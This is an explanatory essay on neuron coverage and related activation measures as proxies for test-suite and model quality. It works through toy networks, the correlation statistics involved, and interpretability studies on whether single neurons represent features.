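# Activation Measures as Indicators of Model Quality

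## The basic terms: activations, test quality and model quality

An activation measure is a number that describes the internal activity of a neural network while it processes a set of inputs. The best-known is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs switches on, which *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced. Another, effective rank, counts roughly how many independent dimensions a layer's activity uses. Researchers have proposed such measures as stand-ins for the quality of a set of tests and the quality of the network itself, both of which are slow and expensive to establish directly. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) still treats the value of coverage measures for transformer language models, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, as an open problem.

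### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the neuron's activation for a given input. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula as σ(Σ wᵢ·Nᵢ + b), where the Nᵢ are the previous layer's outputs, the wᵢ are the weights, b is the bias and σ is the activation function. A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Pei and colleagues note that a neuron whose activation is zero has no influence on the neurons after it, which is roughly what people mean when they call a neuron "off".

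Suppose a network is meant to identify the brighter pixel in images from a two-pixel camera. It has one layer of three ReLU neurons between input and output. Neuron A computes left minus right, neuron B computes right minus left, and neuron C computes the average brightness minus 1. The output is 2A − 2B + C. A positive output means "left", and any other output means "right".

| Image (left, right) | A | B | C | Output | Answer |
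|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | left, correct |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | right, correct |
| (9, 10) | 0 | 1 | 8.5 | 6.5 | left, wrong |

Neuron C causes the problem because it measures average brightness, which has nothing to do with which pixel is brighter, and on bright images its contribution outweighs the other two. Real networks have the same components in far larger numbers, so nobody can find the equivalent of neuron C by eye. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang et al., 2020) includes experiments on an image classifier with 121 layers and 563,210 neurons.

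### Training, testing and the ways a model fails

A training algorithm sets a network's weights by adjusting them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a training set, a collection of examples with the right answers (labels) attached. Developers then measure the trained model on a test set, made up of labelled examples that were not used in training, to learn how well it generalises, meaning how well it performs on new inputs. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) defines a model's correctness as the probability that its answer matches the true one on an input from the distribution of future data. Accuracy on the test set is an estimate of that probability, and a good one only while the test set resembles future data.

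A model is often less accurate in use than on the data its developers collected. Suppose the developers of the two-pixel network collected all their images at dusk, when each pixel takes a whole-number value from 0 to 3. There are 12 such images with unequal pixels, and the network is right on all of them. In daylight the values run from 0 to 10, and the network gets 13 of the 110 images with unequal pixels wrong, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 88%. A change of this kind between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

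An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, write the condition as f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f is the model, x the original input and δ a change too small for a person to notice. One standard way to find δ is to work out whether raising or lowering each pixel pushes the model towards error, and then to change every pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction. On the dusk image (2, 3), the two-pixel network correctly answers "right", with an output of −0.5. Raising the left pixel by 0.15 and lowering the right one by 0.15 changes the output to 0.1, which means "left", although the right pixel is still clearly brighter. For a real digit classifier, Usman and colleagues report 97.87% accuracy on its standard test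 set and 28.37% on adversarial inputs.

### A good test suite is not a good model

Those two percentages describe one model and two test suites. A test suite is the set of inputs on which someone tests a model. Test-suite quality is how well a suite exposes a model's faults. A fault here is a wrong output, or a group of wrong outputs with the same cause, such as the 13 errors that neuron C produces. Model quality is how well the model performs on inputs outside its training set.

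Test quality and model quality can easily differ. The suite of all 110 daylight images is as good as any the two-pixel network could have, since it exposes all 13 errors, but the network itself is poor. Deleting neuron C changes the output to 2A − 2B, which is right for every pair of unequal pixels, so the model becomes flawless. A suite containing only the image (2, 1) is nearly worthless, because both the flawless model and the faulty one pass it. When a model passes every test, either it has no faults or the tests were too weak to find them, and the pass rate alone can't show which.

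*Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) gives a real example, a classifier that was 99.15% accurate on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Byun and Rayadurgam built a generator of new digit images, ran 300,256 of them through the classifier in about six minutes, and collected 1,000 failures. They inspected these by hand and kept 663 as fair tests; the rest had wrong labels or would have confused a person too. The classifier scores zero on a suite of those 663 images because the suite contains only images it got wrong, yet it reads more than 99% of ordinary digits correctly.

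Researchers define test quality and model quality in different ways. Zhang and colleagues define test quality as the ability of tests to expose problems. For Harel-Canada and colleagues, a test suite should reveal defects, consist of natural-looking inputs, and not push the model towards a few outputs. Yang and colleagues assess model quality with measures that centre on adversarial examples, such as the share of them that the model gets wrong. This is a narrow notion of model quality, because a network can do well on these measures and still fail in fog.

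The literature often conflates test quality with model quality. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) examines how coverage correlates with the quality of a test suite. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examines how it correlates with the model's robustness, meaning how well the model's accuracy holds up on perturbed inputs. Ren and colleagues introduce coverage as a way to assess test suites, then list a weak correlation with model quality among its known limitations. Usman and colleagues go furthest, suggesting that developers use high coverage to choose between test sets and between models.

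Test quality and model quality are easy to confuse because a coverage figure depends on both the test suite and the model. If only one of them changes, any difference in coverage must come from that one. Usman and colleagues found that 31% of the neurons in one small network exceeded an activation of 0.5 at least once on a set of 10,000 test digits, compared with 74% in a somewhat larger network on the same digits. These figures alone cannot show whether the digits test the larger network more thoroughly, the larger network is better, or its activations are just higher.

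### Code coverage in ordinary software

Neuron coverage gets its name and its appeal from code coverage, which programmers have used since the 1960s. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage is the share of its branches that the tests take, where each "if" has one branch for when its condition is true and one for when it is false. For example, a program with four statements might read a price, check whether it exceeds 100, subtract 20 if it does, and print the result. A test with a price of 50 executes three of the four statements, for 75% statement coverage. A test with a price of 150 executes all four but takes only one of the two branches, so reaching 100% branch coverage requires both tests.

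Coverage gives limited but reliable information about testing, because tests cannot reveal faults in code they never run. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program whose bug appears for exactly one input value. If the input is a 32-bit number, a random test has one chance in about 4.3 billion of triggering the bug, so testers could run random inputs for a long time without a failure. A coverage report would immediately show that the faulty lines had never run.

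Low coverage guarantees that large parts of a program have not been tested, as Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) point out on Google's testing blog, but high coverage guarantees only that the lines ran. If the third statement in the example subtracts 2 by mistake, the test with a price of 150 runs that statement but reveals the mistake only if it also checks the printed price.

Code coverage is also convenient because it never falls when someone adds a test, does not depend on the order of the tests, and has a maximum of 100%, so a team can see its progress and decide when to stop. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, consider all three properties essential to any coverage measure, whether for neural networks or ordinary programs.

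### Correlation, and the step from correlate to proxy

Most of the evidence on activation measures comes as correlation coefficients. The linear (Pearson) coefficient r measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. For each case, take how far the measure lies from its average and how far the target lies from its own, multiply the two, and add up the products over all cases; then scale the sum so that the result falls between −1 and 1:

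r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The rank (Spearman) coefficient applies the same formula to positions in a ranking. Suppose four test suites have coverage of 10, 20, 30 and 40% and find 1, 2, 3 and 20 faults. Ranking the suites by coverage or by faults gives the same order, so the rank coefficient is 1. The linear coefficient is 0.83 because the points do not lie on a line.

| Linear coefficient | Look of the scatter plot | Variation in the target that a straight line accounts for | Pairs in which the case with the higher measure also has the higher target |
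|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a cloud with no tilt | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | a wide cloud with a visible tilt | 25% | 67% |
| 0.9 | a narrow band along a line | 81% | 86% |

The last column assumes that both quantities follow a joint bell-shaped (normal) distribution. It is probably the most useful column to remember because it shows what a coefficient means for decisions. For example, someone who uses a measure with a correlation of 0.5 to pick the better of two cases will be wrong a third of the time. A negative coefficient means that the target tends to fall as the measure rises. A coefficient of 0 rules out a straight-line trend but not a curved one.

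A measure is a correlate of the target if it tends to vary with the target over some set of cases. A correlation coefficient describes only the cases it was computed from. The measure becomes a proxy when someone uses it in place of the target to make a decision. A proxy has to meet a much stricter requirement, because the relation must hold in the cases being decided.

Code coverage is the standard example of a proxy to use with caution. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) observe that people often use it to estimate a test suite's ability to detect faults. Their paper, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, reports a moderate to high correlation between coverage and effectiveness across suites of all sizes, but typically only a low to moderate one after controlling for size (quoted in a post of the same title on the blog It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021). Size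 is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the measure and the target, because larger suites execute more code and also catch more faults. Coverage is therefore a weak guide for a manager who must choose between two suites of 100 tests each, even though it correlates with effectiveness.

Using a measure as a proxy for quality can also make it a worse indicator, even if it was a sound one before. Martin Fowler's essay *Test Coverage* mentions companies that forbid a release below 87% coverage, and warns that once a number becomes a target, people find easy ways to reach it. The easiest is to write tests that run the code but check nothing, which raises coverage while the suite catches hardly any more faults.

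### Why anyone wants a proxy

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) observe in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* that the full set of faults in a program is usually unknowable. This makes it hard to measure a test suite's quality directly, by comparing the faults it finds with the faults that exist. Neural networks add further difficulties.

Labelling costs money because someone has to know the right output to tell whether the model's output is wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe companies that pay outside firms to supply the right outputs. Byun and Rayadurgam needed only 1.7 seconds per image to check their digits, but digits are among the easiest images to label. Pei and colleagues give the harder example of malware, where even a security professional has trouble telling a malicious file from a harmless one without running it. Activations don't require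 labels, since any input to the model produces them.

Test sets also miss rare cases. A condition that occurs once in 100,000 images has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing at least once in a random test set of 10,000. The missed cases may include dangerous errors, such as one that Pei and colleagues found in a self-driving model from Nvidia. The model correctly steered left on one road image, but on a slightly darker copy it steered right, into the guardrail. Even an imperfect measure would be very useful if it flagged the untested parts of a network before an accident.

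Can we use a statistic of a network's activations instead of test results to judge a test suite, or to judge the network itself?

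## Neuron coverage and the argument for it

Neuron coverage is the oldest activation measure for judging a neural network's tests, and most later ones try to repair it. A neuron counts as covered if its activation exceeds a threshold on at least one input in the test suite:

NC(T, t) = #{n : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T} / N

Here T is the test suite, t is the threshold, out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, N is the number of neurons, and # means "the number of". Pei and colleagues' printed formula has "for all x" instead, which would require a neuron to fire on every input. This is almost certainly a mistake, because adding a test could then never raise coverage, and their description of the experiments counts a neuron as covered if it fires on at least one input.

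Layers differ in how large their activations are, so a threshold of 0.75 might be easy to exceed in one layer and unreachable in the next. Pei and colleagues therefore scale the activations within each layer for each input. They subtract the layer's lowest activation and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest, so the most active neuron gets a 1 and the least active a 0.

Coverage depends heavily on the threshold, which the tester is free to choose. Usman and colleagues measured one image classifier, ResNet20, on its standard test set and got 99% coverage at a threshold of 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

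### Four neurons and three inputs

Take a layer of four ReLU neurons, a suite of three inputs and a threshold of 0.5, without any scaling for now.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 75% |

Input 2 activates the same two neurons as input 1, so it doesn't increase coverage. Input 3 activates neuron 2 for the first time. If we raise the threshold to 0.65, neuron 2 no longer counts as covered, because its activation never exceeds 0.6, and the whole suite reaches only 50% coverage.

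Because neuron 3 uses ReLU, doubling its incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, from 0.3 to 0.6 on input 3. Halving its outgoing weights cancels this exactly, since 0.6 × w/2 = 0.3 × w. The next layer receives the same numbers, so the network gives the same answer to every input. But neuron 3 now exceeds 0.5, which raises coverage from 75% to 100%.

Scaling within the layer removes only part of the problem. If someone doubles all four neurons together, the layer's lowest and highest activations also double, so the scaled values stay the same. But doubling only neuron 3 changes the scaled activations on input 3 from (0, 1, 0.5, 0), where neuron 3 is just short of exceeding the threshold, to (0, 1, 1, 0), and coverage again rises from 75% to 100%. Scaling also makes each neuron's value depend on the other neurons in the layer. If neuron 3 is multiplied by ten instead of two, input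 3 gives (0, 0.2, 1, 0). Neuron 3 now counts as covered, but neuron 2 no longer does, although its weights haven't changed.

A threshold of zero on the raw activations is unaffected by all this, because multiplying a number by a positive factor cannot change whether it is above zero. If the activations are scaled, this is true only for inputs on which the layer's lowest activation is zero. But a threshold of zero is very easy to exceed. Usman and colleagues built test suites of 800 handwritten digits, and even a suite drawn from a single digit class covered 100% of the neurons in their network.

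### Measures with a range for each neuron

*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018) argues that no single threshold can suit every neuron, since some have high outputs that hardly vary while others have low outputs that vary widely. It also objects to the scaling because it discards the strength of the response. For example, activations of (0, 0.6, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.006, 0.003, 0) become identical after scaling.

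Their alternative gives each neuron its own range. They run the whole training set through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron n, lowₙ and highₙ. They call this range the major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region. Because both regions can contain faults, they define separate measures for each. They also define a measure that compares neurons within a layer.

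In the table, U is the number of neurons that exceed highₙ on at least one test, and L is the number that fall below lowₙ on at least one test. The last column uses the three inputs above and assumes that, on the training data, neuron 2 ranged from 0 to 0.5 and the other neurons from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Formula | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Σ sₙ / (k·N) | Cut each neuron's range into k equal sections; sₙ is the number of them that some test lands in | 10/16 = 62.5% (k = 4) |
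| Neuron boundary coverage | (U + L) / 2N | Departures from the training range at either end | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | U / N | Departures at the upper end only | 1/4 = 25% |
| Top-k neuron coverage | #{n : n is among the k most active neurons of its layer on some test} / N | Neurons that have led their layer at least once | 3/4 = 75% (k = 1) |

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations formed by taking the k most active neurons from every layer. The three inputs produce three patterns for k = 1 because a different neuron is most active for each input.

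Rescaling a neuron does not change the three measures that use its training range, as long as the range is recorded again afterwards, because the range and the activations scale by the same factor. Rescaling can still change top-k coverage. For example, tripling neuron 3's activations raises them above neuron 2's on input 3.

The two-pixel network from the previous section shows what the corner-case measures add. A test suite of the dusk images (2, 1) and (1, 2) activates all three neurons, so it has 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of zero, but it finds none of the 13 daylight errors. The errors come from neuron C, which never exceeds 1.5 on the dusk images used for training but reaches 8.5 on the misread image (9, 10). Strong activation coverage detects this increase, and all 13 errors push neuron C above its training maximum. But 96 of the 110 daylight images push at least one neuron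 above its training maximum, and the network reads 83 of those correctly. The images (10, 0) and (0, 10) alone bring strong activation coverage to 100%, and the network reads both correctly.

Boundary coverage can also have a ceiling below 100%. A ReLU neuron's output cannot go below zero, so if its training minimum is zero, no test can cover its lower end. In a network made up entirely of such neurons, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%. Ma and colleagues found that strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage, and they suspected ReLU was the reason.

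Boundary coverage values also don't carry over well from one study to another. On the standard 10,000 test digits, Ma and colleagues report 43.3% boundary coverage for LeNet-1, a very small digit classifier. Usman and colleagues report 0.87% for a LeNet-1 on the same digits, presumably because of differences in training and implementation. Anyone requiring a minimum level of boundary coverage would have to set it separately for each network.

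### The argument in four premises

Why should any of these percentages matter? The reasoning in the two original papers comes down to four premises:

1. Neurons carry what the network has learned.
2. A neuron that stays silent marks learned behaviour that the tests did not exercise.
3. Exercising more of that behaviour exposes more faults.
4. A model that passes a high-coverage suite is therefore better vouched for.

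### Neurons as carriers of learned behaviour

A digit classifier learns to tell a 4 from a 9 without anyone writing the rules. It runs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so any difference in how it processes two images must appear in its activations. Counting neurons individually requires the stronger assumption that separate neurons hold separate pieces of what the network has learned. Otherwise, there would be no reason to treat 75% of the neurons as roughly 75% of the learned behaviour.

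Pei and colleagues draw on earlier research that visualised what neurons respond to. In their account, early layers detect edges and colours, later layers combine these into noses, eyes and wheels, and each neuron tends to extract its own feature independently of the others. They concede in a footnote that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular object. This concession is important because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

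They also ran a small experiment on LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons. They drew 100 pairs of images of the same digit and 100 pairs of different digits, and counted the active neurons shared by the two images in each pair. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Same-digit pairs shared 74.2 of them on average, and different-digit pairs shared 45.9. If each image activated 84 neurons at random, a pair would share about 26, so even images of different digits activate many of the same neurons.

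The set of active neurons clearly depends on the digit. Pei and colleagues take this as confirmation that neuron coverage estimates how many of the network's rules a test suite has exercised. The confirmation is weak because any layer that responds similarly to similar images would give the same result, including one that spreads every feature over dozens of neurons.

### What a silent neuron implies

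The second premise holds in a very strong form for ReLU networks. If a neuron's activation is zero on every test, changing its outgoing weights to any other values would not affect any test result. The test suite therefore provides no evidence about whether those weights are right, just as it provides none about a line of code that no test runs.

This is probably the best step in the argument, but it applies only at a threshold of zero. At 0.5, neuron 3 in the example counts as silent although it passes 0.3 on to the next layer. Coverage alone also can't distinguish between the two explanations that Usman and colleagues give for a neuron no test covers: either the tests are inadequate, or the network doesn't need the neuron and developers can remove it.

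Pei and colleagues compared neuron coverage with code coverage on 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, to see how many neurons ordinary tests leave inactive. For each network, they picked ten test inputs at random and recorded which lines of its Python code ran and which neurons exceeded a scaled activation of 0.75.

| Dataset | Code coverage | Neuron coverage across the three networks |
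|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Road images for steering | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| PDF files, malicious or harmless | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Android apps, malicious or harmless | 100% | 10–28.6% |

Code coverage is useless here because ten inputs already bring it to its maximum. Neuron coverage keeps rising as the suite grows, and the full set of 10,000 test digits covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit classifiers. The experiment shows that neuron coverage can distinguish between suites where code coverage cannot, but not whether those distinctions are related to faults, because a count of the different pixel colours in the test images would also be low after ten images and higher after 10,000.

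### From coverage to faults

The claim that more coverage exposes more faults is probabilistic, and Ma and colleagues take the general reasoning for it from ordinary software testing. If all possible inputs are grouped by the internal state they produce, a hundred tests spread over many groups will reach more varied states than a hundred from one group, and so have a better chance of finding varied faults.

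Pei and colleagues illustrate the point with a network that sorts images into faces and cars. One neuron responds to noses and another to the colour red, and the network misclassifies a face with a red nose as a car. Random test images will rarely include a red-nosed face, so the fault stays hidden. This is a good example of a rare fault, but it does not really support neuron coverage. An ordinary face activates the nose neuron and a red car activates the red one, so both neurons count as covered before any red-nosed face is tested. The fault arises from the combination of the two, which cannot be detected by measuring each neuron separately.

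The experiments in *DeepXplore* use a search program of the same name. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a starting image x that all of them put in the same class c. It then picks one network j and one neuron n that no test has activated so far, and changes the image step by step so as to increase

Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂·fₙ(x)

where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to class c, the sum runs over all the networks except j, and fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n. The first two terms push network j away from the answer that the others keep, and the last pushes the silent neuron towards its threshold. The search on an image ends when the networks disagree. At least one of them must then be wrong, and nobody has to label the image to know it. From 2,000 starting inputs, the program found between 789 and 2,000 such disagreements for each network it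 tested.

Pei and colleagues compared these generated inputs with equally large sets of random test inputs and of adversarial examples. The generated inputs covered on average 34.4% more neurons than the random ones and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones. The program searches for inputs that activate inactive neurons, so the higher coverage shows that the search works, but the comparison doesn't show whether coverage helps find faults.

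A better test of that is to switch the coverage term off, which Pei and colleagues did on digits. They ran the search three times with the term off (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it on (λ₂ = 1). They measured the diversity of the generated images by their average distance from the starting image, where distance is the sum of the changes in all the pixels.

| Run | Neuron coverage, term off → on | Distance from starting image | Disagreements found |
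|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

In the only comparison by Pei and colleagues that isolates coverage, adding the coverage term raised coverage slightly, but the search found 10 to 14% fewer disagreements. They argue that the raw count is a poor guide, since tiny changes to one bad image can produce many more with the same cause, and that the coverage term steers the search towards more varied faults. They may be right, but they measure variety by distance from the starting image. That is an odd way to measure variety of faults, and some of the increase in distance may come simply from pushing the image in an additional direction. A count of distinct causes would have shown whether the faults were more varied, but they do not report one.

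Ma and colleagues checked whether coverage rises when inputs designed to make the network fail are added to a test suite. They added 10,000 adversarial versions to the 10,000 standard test digits, and repeated this for three LeNet classifiers and four attack methods. The table shows their results for LeNet-4 with two of the attacks. The saliency-map attack (JSMA) changes pixels to push the network towards a chosen wrong class, and the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image.

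| Measure | Test digits only | With saliency-map attack | With Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% | 50.1% |
| Boundary | 9.1% | 16.2% | 10.5% |
| Strong activation | 13.5% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| Top-1 | 62.2% | 66.2% | 64.9% |
| Top-1 patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 1,389 |

The increases were sometimes larger on photographs, where one attack raised the ResNet-50 classifier's boundary coverage from 4.1% to 11.5%. Ma and colleagues conclude that higher coverage on their measures potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects but does not guarantee finding new ones. They also found that adding adversarial examples barely changed the original neuron coverage at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75.

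Size is a confounder, since every attacked suite is twice as large as the original and none of these measures can fall when a suite grows. Ma and colleagues report no comparison with 10,000 additional ordinary digits. The pattern count is affected most: for ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs gave 4,999 patterns and 10,000 images gave up to 9,998, so the measure was nearly a count of the images. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Usman and colleagues later kept their suites at 1,000 digits and replaced up to 100 of them with strongly perturbed adversarial ones, and the k-multisection, boundary and strong activation measures still rose.

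A harder problem appears in the Carlini–Wagner column, where adding ten thousand images built to fool the network did not change strong activation coverage at all. Ma and colleagues suggest that this attack makes smaller changes, which disturb the network's internal activity less. If so, the measure responds to how unusual the activations are, and a network can misread an input without producing unusual activations. It can also read unusual inputs correctly, as the two-pixel network did with the 83 daylight images. A comparison between inputs that cause errors and equally novel inputs that don't would separate the effect of errors from that of novelty. Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison on language models and found that erroneous inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy ones.

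### From a well-tested model to a good one

The last premise links the quality of the tests to the quality of the model. It is strongest when the model is held fixed. Suppose a model passes two test suites of equal size, one with 40% coverage and one with 80%. If higher coverage exposes more faults, the second suite gave the model more chances to fail, so passing it is better evidence that the model is sound. Safety engineers already reason this way about ordinary programs. Ma and colleagues cite a space software standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires 100% statement coverage at its two most critical levels.

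In this form the premise depends entirely on the link between coverage and faults, which Harel-Canada and colleagues describe as an implicit assumption and which later studies have tested at length. The premise also requires the model to pass the tests. Coverage doesn't measure whether the answers are right, so a high figure on unlabelled inputs is not evidence of the model's quality. Nor does the premise justify comparing two models by their coverage on the same tests. Rescaling the four-neuron network, for example, raises its coverage from 75% to 100% without changing its answers.

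Neither paper tests this premise directly. The closest test is a retraining experiment by Pei and colleagues on the three digit classifiers. They added 100 of their generated images to the 60,000 training digits, labeled them by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more passes through the data. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than it did with 100 random or 100 adversarial images. This is a real gain in model quality, but the generated images differ from the others in more than coverage, because the program also selects images that make the networks disagree. The experiment did not include a fourth set of 100 images generated with the coverage term off, which would have separated the two explanations.

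## Whether a single neuron stands for a feature

Neuron coverage would be easy to interpret if each neuron stood for one feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The argument for coverage relies on something close to this in its first two premises, which are that neurons carry what the network has learned and that a neuron the tests never activate marks learned behaviour they missed. Researchers have argued since at least 2013 about how closely neurons correspond to features, mostly for reasons unrelated to testing.

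### Neurons that match visual concepts

Some neurons in image classifiers do seem to detect recognisable things. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, checked this against a collection of images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to roughly 1,200 concepts, including lamps, wheels and colours. A neuron in a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, produces an activation at every position in the image, so its strongest activations mark out a region. For each neuron, they kept the top 0.5% of activations across the collection and scored how well the marked region matched each concept:

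IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

For example, if a neuron marks 100 pixels, a lamp occupies 60, and 40 pixels are in both areas, the score is 40/120, or 0.33. A neuron counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if its score for that concept exceeded 0.04.

Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the results for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. For 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer, raters agreed with a description that a person had given earlier. The automatic labels fit 71% of those 194 neurons, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

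The method makes neurons look more specialised than they are. A neuron needs a score of only 0.04 to be labelled with a concept, and if it reaches that score for several concepts, it gets only the label with the highest score. Unlike neuron coverage, the method also discards the weakest 99.5% of activations. A neuron that responds most strongly to lamps may well exceed a coverage threshold on an image without lamps.

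A neuron may match a concept without the network using that neuron. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* by removing neurons one at a time (ablation) from a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one kind of place by more than 10 points.

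Some of those drops could be chance, since one of the 365 classes will always have the largest drop. To check this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, such as 0.6 times neuron 1 plus 0.8 times neuron 2. Removing single neurons caused larger drops in particular classes than removing random directions did, so the specialisation is probably real.

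This is good evidence for the first premise and some evidence for the second. If no test activates the bed neuron, the suite probably contains few bedrooms. But a class usually depends on a group of neurons. Removing the five most important neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. A test suite can activate several of those neurons without including any images of the class.

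### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already questioned whether individual neurons are special. They searched held-out images for those that activated a chosen neuron most, and then for those with the highest values along a random direction in the space of activations. On handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The random directions seemed as meaningful as the neurons, both on digits and on photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information lies in the whole space rather than in individual neurons.

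They judged the similarity by eye and looked only at the top few images, so this is fairly weak evidence. Bau and colleagues tested the same idea quantitatively. They rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces the 256 neurons with 256 random directions at right angles to each other. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts, whereas it should have matched about as many if any direction were as good as a neuron. A longer study using the same method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also found neurons more interpretable than expected for an arbitrary set of axes.

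I think this settles the narrow dispute in favour of neurons, at least for these classifiers.

The rotation also creates a problem for coverage. The next layer can undo it exactly, so the rotated network gives the same answer as the original on every input, yet its coverage figure can differ. Rescaling a single neuron, as described in the previous section, can have the same effect.

### Selective neurons and accuracy

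Another line of work asks whether specialised neurons matter more than others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured specialisation with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.9 on fours and 0.1 on other digits scores 0.8. A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

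They then removed neurons one at a time and recorded how much the network's error grew. In a digit classifier, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095. In a classifier of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to increase the error less.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in overall accuracy, but removing selective neurons lowered accuracy more on the worst-affected class. The two results are compatible because overall accuracy averages over all 365 classes, so a large loss in one barely changes it. Class selectivity is also an imperfect test of whether a neuron stands for a feature, because several classes can share a feature. In a classifier with ten classes, a perfect wheel detector that responds equally to cars, bicycles and lorries and to nothing else would score about 0.64 out of 1. Morcos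 and colleagues say that they did not examine selectivity for features.

Their results on whole networks are a bigger problem for neuron coverage. They trained 200 networks of the same design on the same photographs, and the five that generalised best withstood the removal of neurons better than the five that generalised worst. Across 192 networks trained with different settings, resistance to removal had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. That makes resistance to removal a promising indicator of model quality, although measuring it requires removing neurons as well as recording activations. The results also suggest that better networks depend less on any single neuron.

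Ablation has a limitation here, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out. If several neurons hold the same information, removing one does little damage even when the information is essential. Nor can removing a neuron from a finished network show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. To the usual penalty for wrong answers they added a term that rewards or punishes average selectivity:

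loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α pushes selectivity down, and a positive α pushes it up.

| Network and data | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | reduced | rose by more than 2% at best |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced by a factor of about 2.5 | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | reduced by a factor of about 20 | fell by about 2% |
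| All networks tested | increased | fell significantly |

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether selectivity had merely moved from single neurons to combinations of neurons. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen in those too.

A network can therefore classify images well with hardly any class-selective neurons, so the same coverage figure can mean very different things in two equally accurate networks. Still, the bed neuron is evidence that some neurons in ordinarily trained networks carry specific information. Common training choices also make neurons less class-selective. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, reduced the class-specific information in individual neurons but left accuracy about the same.

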